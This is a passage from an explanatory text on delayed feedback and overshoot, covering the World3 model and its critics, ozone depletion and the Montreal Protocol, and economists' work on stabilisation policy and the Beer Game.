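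Each remedy in the table is a one-time improvement, while output keeps growing. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter and output then quadruples, total pollution returns to its original level. The table does not show what would happen if technology kept improving.

Meadows and colleagues tested an extreme version of that possibility in 2004. They assumed that technology had unlimited potential, cost nothing, worked without errors, and was adopted worldwide within two years. The simulated economy produces 30 times as much in 2080 as in 2000, with one-eighth of the pollution. Population levels off near 9 billion and slowly declines. Only a shortage of workers eventually stops industrial growth.

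World3 can therefore produce growth without collapse, and the disagreement is over how fast and how cheaply technology can improve. Meadows and colleagues call this run "Infinity In, Infinity Out" and do not believe its assumptions. Replacing the world's vehicles, buildings and machinery takes much longer than two years. The run also removes the physical limits and nearly all of the technological delay at once, so it can't show the effect of either change alone.

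### The same policies, 25 years later

In the 1972 book, the runs that avoid collapse limit growth as well as improving technology. In one of them, from 1975, everyone has effective birth control and wants two children on average. Society aims to keep industrial output per person at about its 1975 level. Factories last longer, farmers protect the soil, and each unit of output needs a quarter of the resources and causes a quarter of the pollution. Because of delays, the population still grows considerably before it levels off, but people then have more food and goods per person than the 1970 world average.

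The same policies fail when they start in 2000 instead of 1975, because population and industry have already grown too large. Shortages of food and resources follow before 2100. With the delay, the simulated world uses about as many resources from 1975 to 2000 as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 had the policies started in 1975.

Rough arithmetic supports that comparison. At a quarter of the 1975 rate, 125 years of use equals about 31 years at the full rate. If use instead grows by 2 percent a year from the 1975 rate, 25 years of use equals about 32 years at that rate.

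Within the model, this strongly supports acting early. Waiting lets a problem grow before the correction takes effect, as in the delay equations, but in World3 it also uses up a stock that no later correction can restore. The 1972 team also wrote that a society should approach stability gradually rather than abruptly, and an early start leaves more time to do so.

Such sweeping policies may not be necessary. Thissen's *Investigations into the World3 Model* (1978) studied the behaviour of the whole model and found that a much simpler and less far-reaching policy could make it significantly more stable.

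### The critics and the replies

*The Limits to Growth* appeared in March 1972 amid great publicity. Hecox recalls in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the first press reports concentrated on its dire predictions. Economists and other modellers soon attacked the book.

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", a harsh review of *World Dynamics*, Forrester's book about World3's predecessor. His complaint about the lack of data also applies to World3. For example, the World3 team had no worldwide figures for how pollution affects life expectancy. They tried several plausible curves, found that the choice made little difference to the overall pattern, and used one in which a tenfold increase in pollution barely affects life expectancy and a hundredfold increase greatly reduces it.

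The 1972 book answers this kind of objection by arguing that politicians already make decisions using mental models with the same gaps, and that a written model at least lets others criticise its assumptions. It also argues that the feedback loops determine whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the exact numbers mostly affect the timing. These are good reasons to build the model, but they are weaker support for the book's claim that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century".

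A group at the University of Sussex answered the book with *Models of Doom* (1973), which Hayes considers the most carefully argued of the rebuttals. One complaint he reports is that World3 treats coal, iron, diamonds and building stone as a single resource, and pesticides and reactor waste as a single pollutant. Economists added that the model neglects prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less or find a substitute.

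Meadows and colleagues respond partly with the technology runs described above. They also point out that subsidies and other distortions can keep prices from reflecting rising costs, and that World3 is optimistic in other ways because it leaves out wars, strikes and corruption. Neither side can settle the dispute with World3 alone, because the model has no separate materials that people could substitute for one another.

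Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, found that changing three settings by 10 percent each in 1975 prevented the population collapse. They identified several sensitive settings and tested combinations of them, including a group of three made up of the capital needed per unit of output, the share of output that people consume, and the lifetime of industrial capital.

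All three affect the growth of capital, which is the difference between two larger flows, investment and depreciation. Suppose investment adds 12 percent to capital each year and depreciation removes 7 percent, for net growth of 5 percent. If the investment rate were a tenth lower and the depreciation rate a tenth higher, growth would drop to 3.1 percent. Over 50 years, capital would then grow less than fivefold instead of more than elevenfold.

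Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, ran World3 a million times with randomly varied settings. The outcomes differed widely, with a standard deviation in population of 43 percent of the average. Most runs still showed growth followed by decline. Population rose slowly to the end in only two of the 100 sample runs they plotted.

So the critics were right about the numbers, although the modellers were mostly right about the pattern. The test has limits. Where data were scarce, Heath and colleagues had to choose how much to vary a setting, and they call some of those choices essentially arbitrary. They also varied every setting independently, so several settings rarely shifted together in the helpful direction, as they might under a deliberate policy. And every run used the same equations, so the test can't show whether the equations are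 right. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) still describes World3's long-term predictions as open to considerable doubt, but notes its supporters' reply that most runs end in collapse.

Hayes rebuilt World3 line by line in JavaScript to see how it worked. He counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Only 33 of the equations describe stocks and flows, which have to balance like a set of accounts. The others pass information between sectors and can take almost any form. For instance, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers multiply these four effects and keep the result between 20 and 80 years. They could have added the effects instead, which would give very different results if health services disappeared.

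Hayes agrees that exponential growth cannot last, but concludes that World3 is "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". The modellers say they wanted to show patterns of behaviour, not make predictions. Hayes replies that they also made blunt statements about the future and offered the model as a guide to policy, and that painful policies need rigorous support. In *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2013) similarly warn that a model built and tested for one purpose may be useless for another.

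### Fifty years of data

Researchers can now compare the 1972 runs with half a century of data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) reports that Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted best. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) summarises work by Gaya Herrington, who compared four scenarios from the newer version of the model with the data. Her closest matches were the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, in which declines come only near the end of the century.

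Scenarios with very different endings can all fit past data well because they diverge mainly in the future, so a good fit to the years of growth is weak evidence for any particular collapse.

Nebel and colleagues went further and fitted the model to the data. They selected 35 settings, tried many values for each, kept the best-fitting set, and repeated the process. They measured the error as the typical gap between model and data divided by the average of the data, so a lower value means a better fit.

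| | Standard run | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |
| Population | 0.0213 | 0.0183 |
| Industrial output | 0.8062 | 0.4740 |
| Pollution | 0.6753 | 0.3371 |
| Services per person | 0.9289 | 0.6188 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.4622 | 0.3425 |
| Resources | 0.7027 | 0.7571 |
| Food per person | 1.0589 | 1.1079 |
| Human welfare | 0.0890 | 0.1783 |

The total error fell by 18 percent, mostly because the fit improved for industry, pollution and services. It worsened for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. For food, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates, so an error above 1 means the model typically missed by more than the average growth rate.

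The recalibrated world still collapses because resources run out, and the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on that timing, since the two sectors that might cause a collapse, resources and pollution, are also the hardest to measure. They used fossil fuel consumption to represent all resources and carbon dioxide concentration to represent all pollution.

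Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The largest change was in the lifetime of industrial capital, which rose from 2 years to about 15. But 2 years is an odd starting value for a model whose builders describe capital as lasting decades, so this change may be less informative than it appears.

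Several of the other large changes were to delays. The delay before pollution has an effect rose from 20 years to well over 100. The delay before health services affect lives nearly doubled, to 38 years, while the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from 10 years to about six months. Changes this large suggest that the data do little to constrain the delays. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that carbon dioxide may also have distorted the pollution delay, because natural processes absorb part of what people emit and the rest affects the climate far into the future.

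The chemist Ugo Bardi, who has long defended the model, called the recalibration impressive in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025). The commentary *Limits to Growth Update* describes another evaluation, which found the 1972 analysis right about the direction but expected the limits to arrive later and more gradually. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (2025) added the growth of AI data centres to World3's pollution sector and obtained the expected changes, which shows that the model can be extended this way but not that the results are accurate. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) examines the value judgements built into the choice of scenarios.

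### How much of the collapse comes from delay

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) attributes the collapse to delays, which let population and capital overshoot their limits before the rest of the system can react. This explanation fits some of the book's World3 runs better than others.

A finite resource can cause a rise and fall with no delayed response at all. Let K be the stock of capital and ρ the fraction of the resource that is left:

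K'(t) = K·(aρ − d)

ρ'(t) = −c·K·ρ

Investment adds a fraction aρ to capital each year, which shrinks as the resource becomes harder to obtain, and depreciation removes a fraction d. People use the resource in proportion to both the capital and what remains. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

K = K₀ + (a/c)·(1 − ρ) + (d/c)·ln ρ

where K₀ is the initial capital. Capital peaks when ρ = d/a and then declines towards zero.

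Suppose a is 10 percent, d is 5 percent, and people initially use 0.1 percent of the resource each year. We can compare an immediate response with one in which investment depends on how much of the resource was left ten years earlier.

| | Immediate response | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capital peaks after | 87 years | 89 years |
| Peak, compared with initial capital | 16 times | 23 to 24 times |
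| Time from the peak until half of the capital is gone | 49 years | 41 years |
| Resource left at the end | 20 percent | 13 percent |

The delay makes the peak over 40 percent higher and the fall faster, but the fall happens even without the delay. In that case, the only inertia comes from capital, which lasts about 20 years once built.

In one 1972 run of World3, population stops growing in 1975 and capital in 1985, and nothing is done to save resources. Delays do little harm in a system that changes this slowly, but industrial output still declines eventually because resources run down. In *Investigations into the World3 Model*, Thissen (1976) traced the model's growth and decline to a few assumptions about capital and resources, and later found that this part of the model produces the same pattern in the rest. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) reports the same link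 in much smaller models, where running down a natural resource makes the other stocks grow and then, in most cases, decline faster than they grew.

In their recalibration of World3, Nebel and colleagues made the pollution delay more than five times as long. This moved the pollution peak about 50 years later, but resource depletion still ended growth at about the same time.

Delay matters more in the runs that end in pollution. The environment can absorb a moderate amount of waste indefinitely, so a society that noticed the harm at once could level off in time. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) illustrates this with a minimal model of resources and waste, which settles into a balance if growth responds to waste immediately, though delays may make that balance unstable. In World3, pollution causes harm years after its release, so more harm is already on its way when people notice.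 The erosion loop can then weaken the environment's ability to absorb the pollution.

Resource limits and pollution limits call for different responses. With a resource that never renews, acting forcefully does not risk the swings seen in the shower, because whatever people leave in the ground stays there. The reasons to act gently are that forceful action means giving up growth and that new technology may make the resource less important. With pollution, people also have to allow for harm that has not yet appeared, and shortening the delay can prevent much of the overshoot.

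## The ozone layer: overshoot followed by recovery

Scientists have measured a real pollution limit in the ozone layer, whereas World3 only simulates one. Ozone is a form of oxygen that, high in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. From the 1930s, industry made growing amounts of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it in a later reaction and is then free to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

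| Year | Step | Years after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs will destroy ozone | 0 |
| 1978 | First national bans, on most CFC sprays | 4 |
| 1985 | Report of the Antarctic ozone hole | 11 |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| 1992 | Governments agree to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996 | 18 |
| About 1993 | Chlorine from these chemicals peaks in the lower atmosphere | 19 |
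| About 2000 | Ozone-depleting chemicals peak in the Antarctic stratosphere | 26 |
| 2010 | Deadline for developing countries to end CFC production | 36 |
| About 2040 | Expected recovery outside the polar regions | 66 |
| About 2045 | Expected recovery over the Arctic | 71 |
| About 2066 | Expected recovery over the Antarctic | 92 |

Recovery here means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, before the hole appeared. The expected dates come from the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. They depend on current policies staying in place. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of a new edition has been released, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

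### Acting on a theory

When Molina and Rowland published their warning, nobody had observed any loss of ozone. They predicted it by working out what would happen to CFCs, which nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys. Their prediction was enough for Sweden and the United States to order an end to most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada and Norway followed. Sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because other propellants and pump bottles already existed.

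World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then rose as refrigeration, foams and other uses grew, and by 1987 it was back to about its 1974 level. The early bans kept a good deal of chlorine out of the atmosphere, but they covered only some uses in some countries, and growth elsewhere offset the reductions.

Policymakers acting on a theory also had to rely on estimates that kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone. By 1984 its estimate had dropped to between 2 and 4 percent, which made the case for further action look weaker.

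A year later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about a third thinner each October than in earlier decades. A NASA satellite had also recorded the drop, but its software flagged readings that low as probable errors, and the scientists checking them had not yet published. Although the theory was right about the cause, it was badly wrong about where and how fast the damage would appear. Existing models covered reactions between gases, but over Antarctica, as NOAA (2026) explains, the reactions involve cloud particles that form in the very cold air that a ring of winds traps in winter.

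Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, after the ozone hole had been discovered but while research aircraft were still gathering the measurements that would firmly tie it to chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later said that the talks were not based on the hole, but news of it probably had some influence on the politicians who had to approve the treaty.

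MIT's *Solutions to Assignment #13* (1999), from a course in which students modelled CFCs, concludes that "we need to act before we have irrefutable (and possibly irreversible) evidence". The ozone record supports this, although the same theory could have justified quite different amounts of action in 1979 and 1984. The direction of the effect and the long life of the chemicals stayed the same, and these two facts were enough to justify starting early, even though nobody could say how strong the final response should be.

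### Why ozone kept thinning

World emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals peaked in the late 1980s, but their concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until about 2000. This physical delay of roughly 12 years is within the usual estimate of 10 to 15 years. The policy delay, from the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty, was about as long. Governments could have shortened the policy delay but not the physical one, which depended on how fast air carried the chemicals into the stratosphere.

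The physical delay has two main parts. First, the chemicals kept accumulating in the lower atmosphere until about 1993, because emissions, though falling, still exceeded natural removal. Second, air from the surface takes about five or six years to reach the polar stratosphere.

A rough model of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, shows how large a cut this requires. The model starts with 100 units in the atmosphere, and natural processes remove 1 percent of the gas each year, which is about the real rate. Emissions are 5 units a year, because in the late 1980s they were close to five times the amount removed.

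| Emissions | What happens to the gas in the atmosphere |
|---|---|
| Stay the same | Rises towards 500 units |
| Fall by half | Rises towards 250 units |
| Fall by 80 percent | Stays at 100 units |
| Stop completely | Falls by 1 percent a year and takes 69 years to halve |

The 1987 treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. By the arithmetic above, that would have slowed the buildup of CFCs in the atmosphere without ending it. Old refrigerators and insulating foam added to the problem because they go on leaking CFCs for decades after factories stop making the chemicals.

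The level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen from its peak about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO. If ozone there recovers when expected, it will have spent about 86 years below its 1980 level, nearly all of them after the Montreal Protocol.

Progress this slow is hard to see in any single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong polar winds kept a wide area cold, but NOAA reports that recovery is still on track. A government that judged the treaty by the latest hole would have become complacent in 2025 and alarmed in 2026.

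### Why the layer is recovering

Sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, and ozone loss does not stop this. The hole closes every year when the polar winds break up in spring or early summer and air from elsewhere flows in. Chlorine causes the hole to return, but the amount of chlorine is slowly declining. The damage to the layer is therefore temporary, although the harm to people who developed skin cancer in the meantime is not. Because the layer can recover, the ozone case has no strong counterpart to the erosion loops in World3.

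A chemical property of ozone made recovery possible, but governments still had to cut emissions by far more than half. Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply, so regulators had few factories to deal with. Those companies could also sell the substitutes. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund paid for mostly by richer countries. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier contributions. It also reports that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

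The treaty's design also mattered. Governments began with modest cuts before they knew how much would be needed, and they could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without sending a new agreement to every parliament. They did so quickly as the evidence came in. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

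This approach carried little risk of oscillation because the treaty does not allow CFC production to resume as ozone recovers. The bather in the shower can make the water too hot or too cold, but the stratosphere cannot have too little CFC. For the same reason, ozone is a poor test of the advice to act gently. The only risk of acting too forcefully was economic, and the harm turned out to be small.

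The quick response to ozone depletion had one serious side effect, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, almost three decades after they agreed to limit CFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's projection that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

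Recovery also depends on continued monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foams, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The corrective feedback worked, but scientists took about six years to notice the rise. For HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, a similar gap now exists between the emissions countries report and the amounts scientists find in the air. At the November 2026 meeting, governments asked for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

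Other leaks are legal because the treaty largely exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The 2022 assessment found that more feedstock escapes than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

### The world without a treaty

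In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, global ozone fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065. Deep losses at the poles lasted all year, and summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitudes more than doubled by 2060. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until the early 2050s, then fell almost to zero within about five years, once the air there became cold enough for the kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole.

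These numbers come from a scenario in which people watch the ozone layer disappear for decades and keep expanding production. The scenario is a fair way to measure how dangerous the chemicals were, but a less convincing account of what would have happened if the 1987 talks had failed, since governments would surely have tried again. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013. Their estimate covers a shorter period, so it depends less on the assumption that production would have kept growing. NOAA gives a smaller figure for 2026, estimating that the hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with chemicals at their 2000 levels. This figure leaves out much of the treaty's effect, because the treaty had already held down the 2000 peak.

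A late treaty is a more realistic alternative. If governments in the rough model above wait ten years while emissions grow by 3 percent a year, then stop them all at once, the amount of gas rises from 100 units to 146. Even with no further emissions, it takes another 38 years to fall back to 100, so the ten-year delay keeps the gas above its starting level for 48 years. The calculation leaves out other gases, some of which break down faster, but it shows why a few years mattered so much in the 1980s.

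### Whether the treaty succeeded because it was cheap

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that costs and benefits largely explain the Montreal Protocol, which many people treat as a model for handling slow, global dangers. He cites US government estimates from the time that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits through 2165, at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had joined. A country facing those figures needs no special foresight or public spirit to act. On this reading, the ozone case reveals little about how societies cope with delay when the remedy is expensive.

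The argument that the ozone remedy was cheap is a strong one, but the low cost was not obvious beforehand. Industry had warned of heavy costs, and substitutes for many uses were not ready. DuPont had looked for substitutes after 1974, gave up around 1980 when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 when it seemed likely. The low price was partly a result of the decision to act, so a government that had waited for cheap substitutes might have waited a long time.

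Sunstein's reading explains why governments agreed to act and why they readily tightened the treaty once substitutes appeared, but it explains less about the timing. Governments had a sound theory, a few large producers to deal with and enormous expected benefits, yet they took 13 years to reach a first agreement that was too weak, and five more to set the dates that ended most production in rich countries. Agreement would probably take longer where the remedy costs more and the producers are harder to count. Greater willingness to act in 1987 also could not have removed the chlorine already rising through the atmosphere.

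## Economic policy that arrives late

Governments protecting the ozone layer ran little risk of overcorrecting, but an economy can have too much spending as well as too little. If government spending meant to end a slump arrives during the next boom, it makes the boom worse. Economists who studied this problem in the 1950s made the strongest case that policymakers who respond slowly should hold back.

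### Responding to the level, the total and the trend

A. W. Phillips trained as an electrical engineer before he became an economist at the London School of Economics. *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?* (Scobie, 2020) describes a hydraulic machine that Phillips built to solve the equations of a simple economy and show how that economy would respond over time to a policy change.

Economists usually judged a policy by its eventual result and ignored what happened on the way. In *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy* (1954), Phillips warned that a policy with a satisfactory eventual result might produce unwanted fluctuations before reaching it, or even "cause a previously stable system to become unstable".

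In his basic model, production follows demand after a lag, and demand depends partly on the income that people earn from production. Suppose people spend 75 percent of any change in their income, and something permanently cuts demand by 1 unit. Production falls, so incomes fall, so demand falls again. Without any policy, production ends up 4 units below its target. If y is the deviation of production from the target, G is the extra demand that the government creates, and T is the production lag, then

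T·y'(t) = −0.25·y(t) + G(t) − 1

The government can base G on the level of the deviation, on its accumulated total, or on its trend:

G = −(b·y + c·∫y dt + k·y')

Here b is the response strength, and c and k are the strengths of the other two responses. Engineers call the three responses proportional, integral and derivative control.

A response to the level alone cannot close the gap, because the extra spending would stop as soon as production reached the target. With b = 0.5, production settles 1.33 units short. A response to the total keeps growing until the gap closes, but the total is still large then, so production overshoots. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* compares this to a cruise control that falls short of 60 on a climb and makes up for it by going 80 down the other side. A response to the trend damps the swings by opposing rapid change in either direction.

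The table assumes a production lag of three months and a policy whose effect builds up gradually, with a lag of six months.

| Government responds to | Lasting shortfall | Swings grow if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| Level (b = 0.5) | 1.33 | – |
| Total | 0 | 0.75 |
| Level and total | 0 | 2.25 |
| Level, total and trend (k = 0.25) | 0 | 3.75 |

In this model, a government that responds only to the level does not produce growing swings, however strongly it responds. That result depends on the shape of the lags. Phillips had made each lag a single smoothing stage because more realistic lags gave equations too hard to solve. He then gained access to electronic simulators at the National Physical Laboratory and the aircraft maker Short Brothers and Harland. In *Stabilisation policy and the time-forms of lagged responses* (1957), he reported that realistic lags made stabilisation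 more complex than his earlier models had suggested.

Bueno's *Stabilization Policy Debate, Control Theory and System Dynamics Methodology* rebuilds both versions as stock-and-flow models. The strongest policy (b and c both equal to 8) worked best when the production lag had a single stage, but produced explosive swings when it had three. In the three-stage version, swings become explosive above about 7.3, and no government adds seven units of spending for every unit of lost production. But Bueno's models have no separate delay before policy acts.

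Such a delay greatly lowers the boundary above which swings grow. If the government responds only to the level, production has its three-month lag, and policy has no effect for six months and then its full effect, swings grow once b exceeds 0.95. If the wait is a year, the limit is 0.57. Phillips concluded, in a passage that Bueno quotes, that a correction should start to take effect quickly, and that it matters much less if the full effect takes a long time. He thought the worst arrangement was a long wait followed by an abrupt change, and a statute with a single starting date comes close to that.

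In this model, even a restrained policy (b at half its limit) with a one-year wait cuts the lasting shortfall from 4 units to 1.9.

### How accurate a policy has to be

While Phillips asked when policy makes an economy unstable, Milton Friedman asked when it makes existing fluctuations larger. He answered in his 1951 essay "The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability", which he included in a 1953 book. His 1976 Nobel Prize citation praised his demonstration of how complex stabilisation policy is. Forder and Monnery argue in *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?* that this essay was his most important contribution to the subject, although economists have paid it relatively little attention since.

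Let d be the amount by which income would differ from its average without the policy, and p the amount that the policy adds or subtracts. Their typical sizes, measured as standard deviations, are σd and σp, and their correlation is ρ. A correlation of −1 means that the policy always pushes against the disturbance in exact proportion, and 0 means that its timing is no better than chance. The variance of income with the policy is

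σd² + σp² + 2ρ·σd·σp

Without the policy it is σd². The policy therefore helps only if σp² + 2ρ·σd·σp is negative. Dividing by 2σd·σp gives Friedman's condition:

ρ < −σp/(2σd)

If the policy's effects are as large as the disturbances (σp = σd), the correlation between them has to be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the variance. With random timing, a policy of that size doubles the variance. Even a policy that pushes in the right direction more often than not can increase the variance, because its pushes in the wrong direction add to deviations that were already large.

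A smaller policy needs less accuracy. The last column below shows the variance for a policy whose correlation with the disturbance is −0.6. A variance of 1 means no change.

| Size of policy (σp/σd) | Correlation must be below | Variance at a correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.45 |
| 2.0 | −1.00 | 2.60 |

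The best policy size is σp = −ρσd, which leaves a variance of (1 − ρ²)·σd². If the correlation between the policy's effects and the disturbance is −0.6, the government should aim to offset only 60 percent of a typical disturbance.

Delay matters because it weakens the correlation between a policy and the disturbance it is meant to offset. Suppose a policy copies the pattern of the disturbance exactly, with the opposite sign, but late. Suppose also that disturbances fade irregularly, so that the correlation between today's disturbance and an earlier one halves with each year between them. A full-sized policy then helps only if it arrives within one year, a half-sized policy within two, and a quarter-sized policy within three.

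Regular cycles leave less room for delay. In a six-year cycle, a full-sized policy has to arrive within a year to help, and a half-sized one within about 15 months. If the delay exceeds 18 months, a quarter of the cycle, the policy pushes the wrong way more than the right way and cannot help at any size. In the pure delay equation, swings also stop dying away when the lag reaches a quarter of the cycle.

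Peston (1972), in *Correlation Between Targets and Instruments*, points out that economists used "destabilizing policy" for two different harms, raising the variance and making a stable system unstable. The simplest case of Peston's model shows the difference. Suppose half of any deviation normally carries over into the next year, and policy subtracts some fraction of last year's deviation. Subtracting half is ideal. Subtracting the whole deviation leaves the variance the same as without policy, because each deviation is then followed by one half as large in the opposite direction. Subtracting more than that makes the fluctuations worse than having no policy, but they start to grow without limit only when policy subtracts one and a half times the deviation. A government can therefore make fluctuations considerably worse without producing the runaway swings that would make its mistake obvious.

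The Future of Freedom Foundation, an American group that favours limited government, treats the essay as proof that short-run activist policy was likely to backfire. The algebra does not prove this, because its condition specifies how accurate a policy must be, not how accurate governments are. Friedman had separate reasons to be pessimistic about governments' accuracy. In a 1961 article excerpted by the American research institute AIER, he argued that politics makes governments slow to reverse a discretionary policy that has turned out to be wrong, so its errors last longer than those of an automatic response.

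### Forgetting the orders already on the way

Phillips and Friedman take the government's way of responding as given. Experiments can test whether people allow for a delay when they can see it. The best known is the Beer Game, a board game that MIT developed for management students. Sterman (1987) analysed the results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a widely cited 1989 article.

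Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 on. Only the retailer sees this change, and the players may not talk to one another. Each player puts a dollar into a pot that goes to the team with the lowest costs.

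Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players, including students and senior executives. The games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to have faulty records, so the players he kept were probably a little better than average.

As stocks fell along the chain, players ordered more, and backlogs reached an average peak of 35 cases. When the beer arrived, stocks rose to an average peak of 40. Customer demand had only doubled from four cases to eight, but the factory's weekly orders for new beer reached an average peak of 32. The swings took about 21 weeks from peak to peak.

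The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. The game is too complex to calculate a true optimum, so Sterman's benchmark was the cost of using a simple ordering rule with settings tuned by simulation. Each week the rule had no more information than the players, but whoever tuned it already knew what customers would order, which explains some of the tenfold gap.

Sterman then used the same kind of rule to describe what the players did:

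order = expected demand + b·(target − stock − w·orders on the way)

The weight w is the share of the orders already placed that a player takes into account, so it would be 1 for someone who counted them all. The average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders.

A player who is 12 cases short, waits three weeks for deliveries and orders the full shortage every week will have ordered 36 cases before the first 12 arrive. One factory manager in the experiment ignored all the cases already on order and tried to make up 65 percent of the shortage each week. The distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the manager's own rose to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 surplus cases. Another factory manager, whose distributor's orders rose to 50, counted everything already on order and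 placed orders that swung slightly less than the distributor's.

These results complicate the case for restraint. The best settings in Sterman's simulations were w = 1 and b = 1, which means ordering enough to correct the whole shortage at once and then taking that order into account when ordering again. Strong responses were harmful because players repeated them. Keeping track of existing orders works better than making smaller corrections, though smaller corrections are a good substitute when people cannot keep track.

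When Sterman asked the players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise and fall, and some could not believe the true figures. Many thought better demand forecasts would have helped. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested a version of the game in which all the players knew the probabilities of different levels of demand, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain. Not knowing the likely demand therefore cannot fully explain the swings.

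Governments can make the same mistake when rules they have adopted are not yet in force. Suppose a legislature passes a safety law that takes effect in three years. Accidents continue in the meantime, and legislators who look only at the accident count pass another law each year. When the first law starts to work, two more are on the way, and companies may face three sets of duties where one would have been enough. Companies then complain, accidents fall, and the legislature may repeal more than it should.

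The comparison is imperfect. Legislators presumably remember what they passed last year, and they can postpone or repeal a law before it takes effect, which the players could not do with an order. Beer on order also arrives in full, while a law may arrive late, weakened or with nobody to enforce it, so legislators who count on its full effect could do too little.

Sterman raises the same objection about firms, since real managers do not forget the goods they have on order. He suggests that organisations instead overlook what others have under way. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows its own projects but not everyone else's, so they can all respond to the same shortage of offices. Agencies, states and countries that respond separately to one problem are in a similar position. A cheap remedy would be a shared public list of measures adopted but not yet in force, with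 an honest estimate of what each will do.

Swings can also arise when nobody forgets anything, if people revise their plans faster than suppliers can deliver. In one of Bueno's simulations, a brief rise in government spending set off enormous swings in machinery production when firms tried to close any gap in their equipment within a year. The swings were far smaller when firms took 18 months.

### Forecasts and fixed rules

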